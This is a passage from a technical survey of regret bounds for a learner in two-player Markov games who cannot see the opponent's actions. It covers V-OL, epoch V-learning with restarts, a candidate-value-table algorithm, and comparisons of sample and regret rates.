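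The rest follows from the standard lower bound for bandits. Tian and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to the smaller of $\sqrt{2^H/K}$ and $1/4$, which makes the better machine too hard to find in $K$ episodes. Any learner then has external regret of at least the order of

$$\min\big\{\sqrt{2^HK},\;K\big\}.$$

The game needs at most two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent. Two of the opponent's actions lead to the same next state whatever the learner does. Under the other two, the learner's two actions lead to different states. The opponent uses the first pair in bad states and the second in good ones, so a learner that could see these actions would know at each step whether it was still on the right path. It could then work out the secret one bit at a time, in a few dozen episodes for $H=20$.

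If the opponent's actions are hidden and $H=20$, the learner needs on the order of $2^{20}$ episodes, or about a million, before its regret can grow more slowly than $K$. At one episode a minute, that takes about two years. Ignoring constants, average regret cannot fall below 0.1 until about 100 million episodes or below 0.01 until about 10 billion. With $H=40$, regret cannot grow more slowly than $K$ until about a trillion episodes.

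The learner can still achieve external regret that grows like $\sqrt K$ in the long run. Liu and colleagues point out in their February 2026 paper that the learner can treat each deterministic policy as one action of a single large bandit problem, which gives regret of order $H\sqrt{A^{HS}K}$. This bound is useless in practice because of the factor $A^{HS}$, which is $20^{500}$ in the game with 10 steps, 50 states and 20 actions.

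### When does external regret become achievable?

If the opponent sticks to one Markov policy, the learner faces an ordinary one-player problem, and standard methods have external regret of order $\sqrt K$. Liu, Wang and Jin showed that in other cases, seeing the opponent's actions is not always enough for this guarantee, although the combination lock might suggest it would be.

The proof uses partially observable problems, in which one player never sees the true state, only signals that depend on it. A Markov game can imitate such a problem by using two steps for each step of the problem. The learner chooses its action in the first step, and the opponent's action in the second determines the next signal, which becomes the game's next state. The opponent draws this signal with the probability it would have in the original problem after the same history. The learner sees the opponent's actions,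 but they reveal only the signals, which the player in the original problem would also see.

Some partially observable problems take a number of episodes exponential in $H$ to learn. It follows that, even with visible actions and a constant number of states and actions, external regret can be at least of order $\min\{K,2^H\}$ against an opponent that never changes its history-dependent policy. A similar argument covers an opponent that picks one of only $H$ Markov policies at random for each episode, with a bound smaller by a factor of $H$. (In their November 2026 paper, Liu and colleagues describe sublinear external regret as well established when actions are visible, but the work they cite bounds Nash-value regret.)

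Seeing the opponent's policy helps. Liu and colleagues study a setting in which the learner sees the opponent's actions during the episode and its full policy at the end. The learner can then estimate how each of its own possible policies would have done in that episode. Their algorithm, OP-EXP3, gives each policy a weight that grows exponentially with its estimated total reward. The revealed policies reduce the regret's growth from the square root of the number of policies the learner considers to the square root of that number's logarithm, and the logarithm of $20^{500}$ is about 1,500. Estimating the transitions adds a larger term, so the total regret against the best Markov policy is of order $\sqrt{H^4S^2ABK}$.

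Competing with the best history-dependent policy in hindsight is harder. There are far too many such policies for OP-EXP3 to handle, but the best one is always a best response to some mixture of the opponent's past policies. If the opponent has used only $N$ different policies, the learner need only consider best responses to mixtures of those. A second algorithm does this and keeps regret sublinear as long as $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$.

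If $N$ is exponentially large, even revealed policies do not help. Suppose a game has a single state and two actions per player, and the learner earns 1 at the last step if its action matches the opponent's. The opponent plays a fresh string of $H$ random bits in each episode, so no learner can earn more than 1/2 on average. But a history-dependent policy chosen in hindsight can recognize the episode from the first $H-1$ actions and look up the opponent's last action. With $H=20$ there are 524,288 possible openings, so in a run of a few thousand episodes almost every opening is unique, and the hindsight policy earns nearly 1 per episode. The learner's regret is then nearly 1/2 per episode, although past episodes could not have helped it predict the opponent's last action.

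| What the learner sees of the opponent | How the opponent plays | Compared with the best | External regret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A new Markov policy each episode | Markov policy | At least $\min\{\sqrt{2^HK},K\}$ | Tian and colleagues |
| Actions | One history-dependent policy | Markov policy | At least $\min\{K,2^H\}$ | Liu and colleagues |
| Actions and policies | Any policies | Markov policy | At most $\sqrt{H^4S^2ABK}$ | Liu and colleagues |
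| Actions and policies | $N$ different policies | History-dependent policy | At most $\sqrt{H^4S^2ABK}+\sqrt{H^3SABNK}+HN\sqrt K$ | Liu and colleagues |
| Actions and policies | Any of $2^H$ Markov policies | History-dependent policy | At least $\min\{K,2^H\}$ | Liu and colleagues |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and its upper bounds ignore computing time. OP-EXP3 updates a weight for every policy it considers, which is infeasible for $20^{500}$ policies. Liu and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can achieve sublinear external regret, even if the learner knows the rules, the opponent reveals its policy after every episode, and that policy comes from a small known set of Markov policies. The proof assumes that some problems in NP, such as deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, have no fast randomized algorithm.

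### Why the Nash value is the natural benchmark

Opponents rarely reveal their policies, so a learner that cannot see its opponent's actions needs a weaker target than the best policy in hindsight. The Nash value is suitable because one fixed policy, $\mu^*$, secures it against any opponent. The best policy in hindsight earns at least as much as $\mu^*$ would have earned, so Nash-value regret never exceeds external regret. The combination lock is hard only under external regret. The opponent can always steer play to a bad state, so the Nash value is $1/2-\epsilon$, and even a learner that never finds the secret earns that much. That learner has no Nash-value regret, although its external regret may be very large.

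External regret is also flawed when the opponent adapts to the learner, because it assumes that the opponent would have played the same way against any policy. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) therefore uses policy regret, which compares the learner's reward with what the best fixed policy would have earned, given how the opponent would have responded to it. If the opponent always best-responds to the learner's current policy, the best fixed policy earns the Nash value, so the policy-regret benchmark equals the Nash value.

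### V-OL

Tian and colleagues' algorithm, V-OL, is the max-player's half of V-learning with one new parameter, $G\ge1$. The learner keeps upper state values and running losses, and updates them from its own action, the reward and the next state as before. The learning rate, bonus and step size become

$$\alpha_t=\frac{GH+1}{GH+t},\qquad \beta_t=c\sqrt{\frac{GH^3A\,\iota}{t}},\qquad \eta_t=\sqrt{\frac{GH\log A}{At}} .$$

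With $G=1$, the learning rate is the same as in self-play. A larger $G$ gives more weight to recent visits. In a ten-step game, after 1,000 visits to a state, the latest ten carry about 10 per cent of the weight if $G=1$ and about 62 per cent if $G=10$. V-OL does not have to output an equilibrium, so it can discard its old policies and store on the order of $HSA$ numbers however long it plays.

### What goes wrong with one player

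The upper estimate $\overline V$ stays above the Nash value against any opponent, so this half of the self-play proof carries over unchanged. The learner's Nash-value regret is therefore at most the total amount by which $\overline V_1$ exceeds what the learner earns.

The other half fails because it needs the min-player's lower estimate. A lone learner could also keep a lower table, but it could not guarantee that the table stayed below the Nash value, because that depends on the opponent's bandit algorithm having low regret. Comparing $\overline V$ with the value of the current policies instead leaves the surplus described earlier, because the weights count each past reward slightly more than once.

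Let $E_h$ be the amount by which $\overline V_h$ exceeds the value of the current policies at the state visited at step $h$, summed over all $K$ episodes. Up to constants and small noise terms,

$$E_h\ \le\ HS+\Big(1+\frac{1}{GH}\Big)E_{h+1}+\frac KG+\text{the bonuses at step }h .$$

This is the self-play recursion with an extra term, $K/G$, for the surplus. With the self-play learning rate, the surplus can reach 1 per episode at each step, and the new rate divides it by $G$. Over $H$ steps and $K$ episodes, the surplus can total $KH/G$. With $G=1$, this is $KH$, the learner's maximum total reward, so the bound is trivial.

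The X/Y game shows how old rewards distort the estimates. Suppose the min-player always chooses action 1 on the first 1,000 visits to Y, and the learner earns 1 each time. The min-player then switches to its equilibrium mixture, which gives the learner an average of 1/3 whatever the learner does. X is worth 1/2, so the learner should now prefer X, but its estimate for Y is still close to 1. Ignoring bonuses, the estimate takes about 590 more visits to fall below 1/2 if $G=1$, and about 70 if $G=10$. The learner gains more during the first 1,000 visits than it later loses by choosing Y. The proof can't rely on such gains, because it compares the learner's reward with the learner's estimates and has to bound the total error in those estimates.

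With a larger $G$, the learner forgets old rewards faster, and its estimates effectively use only about the latest $t/(GH)$ visits. This makes the estimates noisier, so the learner needs a larger bonus. The bonuses add up to about $\sqrt{GH^5SAK}$.

### Balancing the two errors

Leaving out logarithms and a small term that does not grow with $K$, the regret of V-OL is therefore at most on the order of

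$$\sqrt{GH^5SAK}+\frac{KH}{G}.$$

The example game with 10 steps, 50 states and 20 actions for the learner shows the trade-off. After $10^{12}$ episodes, the two terms have the following values per episode, where the largest possible reward is 10.

| $G$ | From noise | From old rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10 | 10.01 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.001 |

The terms are equal when $G=H^{-1}(K/SA)^{1/3}$, and substituting this gives

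$$\text{Nash-value regret}\ \le\ \tilde O\big(H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}\big).$$

This choice requires $K\ge H^3SA$, since $G$ must be at least 1. For shorter runs, Tian and colleagues state a different bound, but it is larger than $KH$ and therefore trivial. The learner must also know $K$ in advance to set $G$, or restart with a new $G$ each time the number of episodes doubles.

For the combination lock with $S=A=2$, the threshold $H^3SA$ is 32,000 episodes when $H=20$, compared with about a million for external regret. When $H=40$, it is 256,000, compared with about a trillion. V-OL is also fast, which does not contradict the parity result because its regret is measured only against the Nash value.

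With regret of order $K^{2/3}$, bringing the average regret per episode below $\epsilon$ takes about $H^6SA/\epsilon^3$ episodes, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of episodes by eight. In the example game, V-OL takes $10^{12}$ episodes to reach an average of 0.1, regardless of $B$. Q-OL, which requires observing the opponent's actions, takes about $2\times10^{11}$ episodes if the opponent also has 20 actions, and that number grows in proportion to $B$.

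V-OL can do better against a weak opponent than its bound suggests. The proof limits how far the learner's reward falls below $\overline V$ as well as below $V^*$, and $\overline V$ stays high if the opponent keeps playing badly. If the min-player always chose action 1 at Y, the estimate there would stay near 1 or above it, and the learner would be guaranteed to earn close to that much.

Tian and colleagues gave the first sublinear regret bound for a learner who cannot see the opponent's actions, but they left open whether the rate could be improved. Liu and colleagues showed in 2026 that it can be.

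### Several opponents as one

A bound without $B$ is most useful when the learner has several opponents. Suppose $m$ players each choose an action at every step, and one of them runs V-OL. The only feedback V-OL uses is that player's reward and the next state, so the other players can be treated as a single opponent whose action is a list of $m-1$ actions. The theorem then applies with $B$ equal to the product of their action counts, which does not appear in the bound. With ten opponents who have ten actions each, a joint-action method would have to handle one opponent with ten billion actions, while V-OL's regret bound, memory and computation per step are the same as with one opponent.

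V-OL's guarantee does not require the other players' payoffs to be opposed to the learner's or to each other's, because the updates use only the learner's own reward and the proof makes no use of the others'. The benchmark is then the reward the learner could secure if all the others colluded against it, which Tian and colleagues note is never more than it would get at a Nash equilibrium of the full game. It can be much less when the players have interests in common. For example, if two players each receive 1 for choosing the same one of two actions and 0 otherwise, they could earn 1 every time by agreeing on an action, but V-OL guarantees only the 1/2 that either could secure alone by choosing at random.

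## Can regret against a hidden opponent fall to the square root of K?

Yes, but the only known algorithm that achieves this against every opponent is far too slow to run. V-OL's regret grows like $K^{2/3}$, and no method can do better than $\sqrt K$, because even one-player problems require that much. After a million episodes, the two rates are 10,000 and 1,000, leaving out constants. Junyan Liu, Haipeng Luo, Lillian Ratliff and Zihan Zhang closed this gap in two 2026 papers. In February they gave a fast algorithm that achieves $\sqrt K$ regret against opponents that change little, and in November they gave the slow algorithm that achieves it against every opponent.

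### A benchmark that depends on how the opponent played

Nash-value regret asks little of a learner whose opponent is weak, and external regret can ask too much. In February, Liu and colleagues proposed a benchmark between the two. They define the empirical Nash value by Shapley's recursion with one change. At each state, the min-player may use only the mixtures that the real opponent used there in one of the $K$ episodes:

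$$V_h^{\text{emp}}(s)=\max_x\min_{k\le K}\sum_{a,b}x(a)\,\nu_h^k(b\mid s)\Big(r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^{\text{emp}}(s')\Big)$$

The restricted min-player can still combine mixtures from different episodes, for example by playing at X as it did in episode 3 and at Y as it did in episode 7. Empirical Nash-value regret is the sum over episodes of $V_1^{\text{emp}}(s_1^k)-V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_1^k)$.

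The rock-paper-scissors opponent from the earlier example plays rock for half the rounds and paper for the other half. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss $-1$, the Nash value is 0, and the best policy in hindsight, always playing paper, earns 1/2 on average. The new benchmark, the empirical Nash value, assumes an opponent that can choose only rock or paper in each round. It is 1/3 here, because a learner who plays paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third earns 1/3 on average against either move, and no mixture guarantees more.

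The same order holds in every game. Taking options away from the min-player cannot lower the value, so $V^{\text{emp}}$ is at least $V^*$, and empirical Nash-value regret is at least Nash-value regret. The policy that attains $V^{\text{emp}}$ earns at least that much against each of the $K$ policies the opponent used. The best policy in hindsight does at least as well in total, so empirical Nash-value regret never exceeds external regret.

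If the opponent follows one Markov policy throughout, the minimum at each state is over a single mixture. The recursion therefore computes the value of a best response to that policy, and the new regret equals external regret. For example, if the min-player in the X/Y game always chooses action 1, the empirical Nash value is 1, while the Nash value is 5/12.

The new benchmark also avoids the difficulty of the combination lock, a game in which low external regret is unattainable. In that game, the opponent treats each of the two states at the last step as the bad one in some episodes. The restricted min-player may treat both as bad in every episode, so the empirical Nash value is $1/2-\epsilon$, equal to the Nash value.

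### Forgetting by epochs

The February paper's fast algorithm builds on epoch V-learning, which restarts the bandit algorithm at a state after every epoch of visits. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design for self-play. When an epoch with $n$ visits ends, the algorithm averages the reward plus next-state value over that epoch alone, then adds a bonus on the order of $\sqrt{H^2A/n}$ to get the state's new value.

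Each epoch is $1+\eta$ times as long as the one before. Mao and colleagues fixed $\eta$ at $1/H$, whereas Liu and colleagues let it vary. When an epoch ends, it contains about $\eta/(1+\eta)$ of all visits so far, which is 9 per cent for $\eta=0.1$ and 1 per cent for $\eta=0.01$. A small $\eta$ therefore makes the learner forget quickly, as a large $G$ does in V-OL.

The regret bound depends on how much the opponent varies. Let $\nu_h^{\text{emp}}(\cdot\mid s)$ be the min-player's equilibrium mixture at $s$ in the restricted game, where it may also randomize among its past mixtures. The measure of variation is

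$$C=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{TV}\big(\nu_h^k(\cdot\mid s_h^k),\,\nu_h^{\text{emp}}(\cdot\mid s_h^k)\big),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two mixtures give to the same set of actions. $C$ is 0 for a fixed opponent and at most $HK$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Liu and colleagues prove that empirical Nash-value regret is at most

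$$\eta H^3C+\sqrt{\frac{H^4SAK}{\eta}} .$$

(They define $S$ as the number of states in the whole game, but their proof adds up states one step at a time, so the formula also holds with $S$ as the number per step.)

The second term comes from noise, which grows with the number of epochs because each epoch has fewer visits to average over. A state goes through about $\log K/\eta$ epochs. The first term comes from delay, since the learner always acts on the previous epoch's estimate. If all epochs had the same length, the changes from one estimate to the next would cancel in the sum, except for the first and last estimates. Because the epochs grow, the sum also includes $\eta$ times the total amount by which the estimates exceed the empirical Nash value. Apart from noise and bonuses, the estimates can exceed that value only if the opponent played worse than its restricted equilibrium mixture.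 A distance of $\delta$ from that mixture at one step can raise the learner's reward by at most $2H\delta$, so $C$ limits the excess.

Against a fixed opponent, $C$ is 0, and $\eta=1/H$ gives external regret on the order of $\sqrt{H^5SAK}$. In the game with 10 steps, 50 states and 20 actions, average regret falls to 0.1 after about $10^{10}$ episodes, compared with $10^{12}$ for V-OL. Tian and colleagues had left open whether any form of V-learning could reach $\sqrt K$ even in this easy case. For larger $C$, the best choice of $\eta$ gives regret that grows like $\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3}$, which is still of order $\sqrt K$ if $C$ is at most $\sqrt K$.

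### Restarting when the opponent changes

That choice of $\eta$ requires knowing $C$, which depends on policies the learner never sees. $C$ can also overstate the difficulty. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the opponent's restricted equilibrium mixture is 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper. The opponent's actual play is 2/3 away from that mixture in the first half and 1/3 away in the second, so $C=K/2$, although the opponent changed its policy only once.

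Liu and colleagues therefore also use $L$, which is one plus the number of times the opponent changes policy between episodes. Here $L$ is 2. Their final algorithm has empirical Nash-value regret on the order of

$$\min\big\{\sqrt K+(CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\big\},$$

leaving out the factors of $H$, $S$ and $A$, and it needs to know neither $C$ nor $L$. With a million rounds of the rock-paper-scissors example, the left-hand expression is about 8,900 and the right-hand one about 1,400. When $C$ is close to $K$, the right-hand one is smaller as long as $L$ is below about $K^{1/3}$, or 100 in a million episodes. An opponent that changes its policy very slightly in every episode has the opposite profile, with $L=K$ but a small $C$.

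The algorithm runs epoch V-learning with restarts. During each run, it adds up the estimated value of the initial state minus the reward received, with an allowance for chance. The estimate is at least the empirical Nash value with high probability, so this sum is a computable upper bound on the learner's regret. If the opponent keeps the same policy and $\eta$ is $1/H$, the sum should stay below a known threshold of order $\sqrt n$ after $n$ episodes. If the sum crosses the threshold, the opponent must have changed policy, so the learner restarts.

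An opponent that changes constantly would trigger too many restarts, so the learner gradually allows for a larger $C$. It makes four runs with $\eta=1/H$ and then one with $\eta=1/(4H)$. If that run also crosses its threshold, it makes 16 runs with $1/H$ and one with $1/(16H)$, and so on. This schedule gives the short runs and the long run in each round regret bounds of the same order, so the algorithm gets the smaller of the two expressions.

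These bounds hold for an opponent that chooses its policies without regard to the learner's past actions. If the opponent adapts to those actions, the empirical Nash value depends on policies it has not yet chosen, so the proof must cover a grid of possible values, which can increase the dependence on $S$. In either case, the rate returns to $K^{2/3}$ when $C$ and $L$ are both large. With $C=HK$, the full bound is $H^{2/3}$ times V-OL's, though it covers a stronger kind of regret.

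### Why the estimates lag

In their November paper, *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) traced the $K^{2/3}$ rate to the way V-learning passes values from one step to the next. They count losses instead of rewards. Suppose an episode has two steps and play always reaches the same second-step state. The loss in that state is 0 in each of the first 990,000 of a million episodes and 1 in each of the last 10,000.

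A learner that estimates the state's loss by averaging all its visits has an estimate of $j/(990{,}000+j)$ after $j$ visits with loss 1, which reaches only 0.01 by the end. Over the last 10,000 episodes, the estimates passed up to the first step add up to about 50, while the learner loses 10,000. The bandit algorithm at the first step therefore receives almost no feedback that would steer it away from the state.

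When the min-player at Y switched from always playing action 1 to its equilibrium mixture, the learner's earlier gains more than made up for its slow response. Here it has no such gains. If the first step also offers an action that leads to a state with no loss, the Nash value of the loss is 0, and the 990,000 episodes with no loss only match that value.

An estimate could give more weight to recent visits, but it would then be noisier. If it uses about $W$ visits, slow adaptation can add regret on the order of $W$, and repeatedly relearning the right action adds regret on the order of $K/\sqrt W$. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, the regret is as follows.

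| Visits used, $W$ | Cost of adapting slowly | Cost of relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The best compromise is $W=K^{2/3}$, which gives regret of the same order. Liu and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for epoch V-learning with a fixed $\eta$. For every $K$ and every $\eta$ up to 1/2, there is a two-step game with a few states and actions in which the algorithm's expected Nash-value regret is at least $K^{2/3}/192$.

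The proof uses one game for small $\eta$ and another for large $\eta$. If $\eta$ is at most $K^{-1/3}$, the opponent never changes, and one of three first-step actions is slightly worse than the others. With a million episodes, the difference in loss is 1/4,800, and no epoch has more than 40,000 visits, which is too few to detect that difference. Each new bandit algorithm starts from scratch and chooses the worse action at least a quarter of the time, averaged over the three choices of which action is worse.

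If $\eta$ is larger, one of the three actions leads to a risky state and the other two lead to a state with zero loss. The risky state has zero loss until a certain episode and a loss of 1 per visit from then on. The learner's loss estimate for the risky state stays at 0 until the current epoch ends, so it keeps going there. With $\eta=0.1$ and a million episodes, the learner incurs a loss of at least 1,100 if the switch happens at the worst time.

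The result covers only one algorithm. It does not extend to V-OL, to V-learning in general, or to the restarting algorithm of the February paper. In both games the opponent changes policy at most once, so $L$ is at most 2 and the restarting algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt K$. Liu and colleagues regard the mismatch between local estimates and the loss of a whole episode as a basic difficulty for methods that learn step by step, but their theorem does not settle whether all such methods are limited to $K^{2/3}$ regret.

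### Many value tables at once

The November algorithm avoids the lag because it doesn't keep a running estimate of the values. It starts with a huge list of candidate value tables, each a guess at the remaining loss from every state, and learns which tables to trust. It divides all losses by $H$ to keep the numbers between 0 and 1. Each entry of a table is a multiple of $1/(HK)$, and the entries for the initial states are 0.

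The learner keeps a global weight $w(v)$ for each table $v$. For each table and state, it also learns a local action rule $\pi_h(\cdot\mid s,v)$, a distribution over its own actions, assuming that $v$ is right. At state $s$, it averages all the tables' rules using mixing weights $q_h(v\mid s)$, which may vary by state, and draws its action from the result.

After a move from $s$ to $s'$ with loss $\ell$, each table has a residual of

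$$\frac{\ell}{H}+v_{h+1}(s')-v_h(s).$$

A positive residual means the table underestimated the remaining loss. The learner treats the residuals as losses in an exponential-weights update, which lowers the weight of tables with large residuals and of actions with large residuals within each table's rule. It sees the result of only one action, so it uses importance weighting with implicit exploration, as V-learning does.

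If the learner followed a single table for a whole episode, the residuals would sum to the episode's true loss divided by $H$, because each table entry appears once with a plus and once with a minus and so cancels. In the lag example, a table with a 0 for the state where the loss occurs would receive the full loss in each of the last 10,000 episodes, however many episodes without loss came before. A table with a high entry for that state would receive a large residual at the first step and a matching credit at the second.

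When a table close to the Nash values is combined with Nash mixtures, its average residual is at most zero at every state after the first step and at most the Nash value divided by $H$ at the first step, whatever the opponent does. The algorithm therefore has a good table and rule to compete with, even without having access to them. For the stronger benchmark, the proof uses a table close to the empirical Nash values instead.

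### Keeping the steps consistent

But the learner mixes many tables, so the cancellation can fail. Suppose its first action decides whether X or Y comes next. In one table, the loss is 0 at X and 1/2 at Y. In the other, these values are swapped. Both tables have a global weight of 1/2. Each table's rule chooses the action that leads to the state with loss 0 in that table, so the prediction at the first step is always 0. When play reaches X, the average entry for X under the global weights is 1/4. The residuals then add up to 1/4 less than the true scaled loss, and the learner underestimates its policy's loss.

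It can remove this mismatch by giving all the mixing weight at X to the table with the lowest entry there. This rule never leaves a harmful mismatch, whatever the transitions are. But the table with the lowest entry may have a tiny global weight. The update must multiply that table's residual by $q_h(v\mid s)/w(v)$, which is 1,000 if the mixing weight is 1 and the global weight is 0.001. Such large factors make learning very noisy.

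Before each episode, the learner therefore chooses the mixing weights that minimize the mismatch plus a noise penalty in the worst case over all possible transitions, since the opponent may have an action that it has not yet used. Liu and colleagues prove that this worst case is at most $2(A+1)S_{\text{all}}\lambda$ per episode, where $\lambda$ is the learning rate and $S_{\text{all}}$ is the total number of states across all steps.

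The other part of the regret is the cost of finding a good table and rule. As usual with exponential weights, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of tables, which is at most $S_{\text{all}}\log(HK+1)$. Without logarithms, the regret divided by $H$ is at most on the order of

$$\frac{HS_{\text{all}}}{\lambda}+AS_{\text{all}}\lambda K .$$

The two terms are equal when $\lambda=\sqrt{H/(AK)}$, and multiplying by $H$ gives

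$$\text{empirical Nash-value regret}\ \le\ \tilde O\big(H^{3/2}S_{\text{all}}\sqrt{AK}\big).$$

If $S$ is the number of states per step, as in the other bounds, then $S_{\text{all}} = HS$ and the bound becomes $\tilde O(H^{5/2}S\sqrt{AK})$. It does not depend on $B$, and it holds with high probability even if the opponent adapts to past play. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 contributed materially to the algorithm and the proofs, which they checked themselves.

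### What the better rate costs

The algorithm stores every local action rule for every table. In the three-state X/Y game with a million episodes, a table has two free entries, for X and Y, and each can take about a million values, so there are about $10^{12}$ tables. The running-time bound grows with the number of tables to the power 7/2, which gives about $10^{42}$ per episode. In the game with 10 steps and 50 states per step, the number of tables is close to $10^{3000}$. It is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same rate.

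The table below shows how many episodes it takes under each bound for the average regret per episode to fall below a given level in that larger game, where the learner has 20 actions. The counts omit constants and logarithms.

| Method | Kind of regret | Average below 0.1 | Average below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-OL, any opponent | Nash-value | $10^{12}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| Restarted epoch V-learning, fixed opponent | Empirical Nash-value | $10^{10}$ | $10^{12}$ |
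| Restarted epoch V-learning, any opponent | Empirical Nash-value | $10^{14}$ | $10^{17}$ |
| Candidate tables, any opponent | Empirical Nash-value | $5\times10^{11}$ | $5\times10^{13}$ |
| Lower bound for any method | Both | $10^{8}$ | $10^{10}$ |

The candidate-table method's bound is proportional to $S$ instead of $S^{1/3}$, so it is better than V-OL's only after about $H^3S^4A$ episodes, or $10^{11}$ in this game. The lower bound comes from one-player problems and is $H\sqrt{S_{\text{all}}AK}$, or $H^{3/2}\sqrt{SAK}$ in terms of states per step. The candidate-table bound matches it in $K$ and $A$ but is larger by a factor of $H\sqrt S$, which is about 70 in this game. The two bounds therefore differ by a factor of about 5,000 in the number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret. Nobody knows whether a sharper analysis or a stronger lower bound will close this gap.

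### An earlier bound with a lower target

In 2025, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy) already gave a bound of order $\sqrt K$, but for a different kind of regret. It studies robust Markov decision processes, where each state and action has a set of possible outcome distributions and nature picks one from the set each time, as an adversary might. The regret is $\tilde O(H\sqrt{S^3AK})$ if the total reward of an episode is at most 1, which corresponds to $\tilde O(H^2\sqrt{S^3AK})$ for rewards of up to 1 per step.

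Their method learns with a simulated prediction market. Each possible model of the environment has a bettor, which wagers on the next outcome whenever its model disagrees with the market's forecast. Total wealth stays constant, so no bettor can keep winning forever. The bettor with the correct model would win regularly if the forecasts were often wrong, so they cannot be wrong often. Appel and Kosoy note that their algorithm is not computationally efficient either.

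In a robust model, nature chooses after the learner has acted and can react to its action, whereas the opponent in a Markov game must choose at the same time as the learner. Suppose that at state X the min-player alternates between its two actions from one episode to the next, so that either action of the learner can bring a reward of 0 or 1. A robust model that allows for this lets nature pick 0 every time. The benchmark is then 0, and a learner that earned nothing at X would have no regret, even though the Nash value and the empirical Nash value are both 1/2. In their November paper, Liu and colleagues conclude that the earlier guarantee does not carry over to their setting.

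A guarantee does carry over in the opposite direction, from simultaneous moves to a min-player that moves second. Such a game becomes simultaneous if we count each complete rule for replying to the learner's actions as one action of the min-player. This makes $B$ much larger, but $B$ does not appear in the bounds for V-OL or the candidate-table algorithm, so both bounds also hold against an opponent that reacts to the learner's action.

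## When does avoiding the joint-action table pay off?

In self-play, the best proven sample bound for V-learning is lower than the best one for a joint-action table only if both players have more than $H^2$ actions, or 100 in a ten-step game. With a simulator or more players, the advantage appears with far fewer actions. V-learning ignores the opponent's actions and learns state values instead of Q-values. Later work separated these two changes and found that only the first reduces the number of samples.

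### Q-values over the learner's own actions

Li, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model*, kept the Q-values and dropped only the opponent's actions from them. Their algorithm, Q-FTRL, learns from a simulator. Like Shapley's recursion, it works backward from the last step, finishing each step before moving to the previous one, so the next step's values $\hat V_{h+1}$ stay fixed while the players learn step $h$.

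Learning at a step takes many rounds. In each round, the max-player tries each of its $A$ actions once at every state. For each try, the min-player draws an action from its current mixture, and the simulator returns a next state $s'$. The max-player uses only the reward $r$ and $s'$. In round $n$ it updates an own-action table and then its mixture:

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_n)\,Q_h(s,a)+\alpha_n\big(r+\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big),\qquad \mu_h(a\mid s)\ \propto\ e^{\eta_n Q_h(s,a)}$$

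The min-player does the same with its $B$ actions and its own rewards. At the end, each player outputs a weighted average of the mixtures it used. The state value is the corresponding average of its estimates plus a bonus.

At state Y of the X/Y game, a round takes four simulator calls. If the min-player draws action 2 both times, the max-player learns that its action 1 earned 0 and its action 2 earned 1/2. Under V-learning, the max-player would see only one of these numbers and use importance weighting to make up for the other.

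Q-FTRL uses its own-action table as V-learning uses its running losses, which are the same kind of average with the sign flipped. It does not simply choose the table's largest entry, which would fail against an opponent that changes strategy.

Li and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows like $H^3/\epsilon^2$ and depends on the number of actions only through logarithms. A round costs $A+B$ calls for each state and step, so the total is

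$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^4S(A+B)}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

calls. V-learning tries only one action per visit, so it is the number of visits that grows with the number of actions.

Li and colleagues also show that any method needs at least on the order of $H^4S\max(A,B)/\epsilon^2$ calls, so Q-FTRL is optimal for two players up to logarithmic factors. Q-FTRL's bound holds for every $\epsilon$ up to $H$, whereas Nash-VI's main bound holds only when $\epsilon$ is small. In the game with 10 steps, 50 states, 20 actions per player and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is $2\times10^9$ calls for Q-FTRL and $10^{11}$ steps of play for V-learning, and the main term for Nash-VI is $2\times10^{10}$ steps of play.

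Part of this advantage comes from the simulator, which lets the players sample any state. Players who learn from episodes must reach a state to learn about it, and Li and colleagues point out that these players would waste information if they finished learning a later step before starting on an earlier one. V-learning therefore has to learn from next-step values that are still changing.

### One algorithm, two tables

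*Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) approaches the question from the other side, by showing that one can rewrite V-learning with a full joint-action table. It considers the full-information setting, in which the players know the rules and can compute every average exactly. In each iteration $t$, each state gets new mixtures from a bandit-style rule. The version with a joint-action table then computes

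$$Q_h^t=(1-\alpha_t)\,Q_h^{t-1}+\alpha_t\big(r_h+P_h v_{h+1}^t\big),$$

where $v_{h+1}^t(s')$ is the average of $Q_{h+1}^t(s',\cdot,\cdot)$ under the current mixtures, and $P_h$ averages over next states. The version with state values computes

$$V_h^t=(1-\alpha_t)\,V_h^{t-1}+\alpha_t\,v_h^t,$$

where $v_h^t$ is now the average of $r_h+P_hV_{h+1}^t$ under the same mixtures. The two versions are the same algorithm because, in every iteration,

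$$Q_h^t(s,a,b)=r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^t(s').$$

The proof is by induction. Suppose the identity holds at step $h$ in the previous iteration and at step $h+1$ in this one. Then the two versions have the same $v_{h+1}^t$. Substituting the old identity into the Q-update gives

$$Q_h^t=r_h+P_h\big[(1-\alpha_t)V_{h+1}^{t-1}+\alpha_t v_{h+1}^t\big],$$

and the expression in brackets is the new $V_{h+1}^t$. The starting values don't matter, because the first learning rate is 1.

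For players who know the rules, then, the joint-action table contains nothing that the state values don't already determine.

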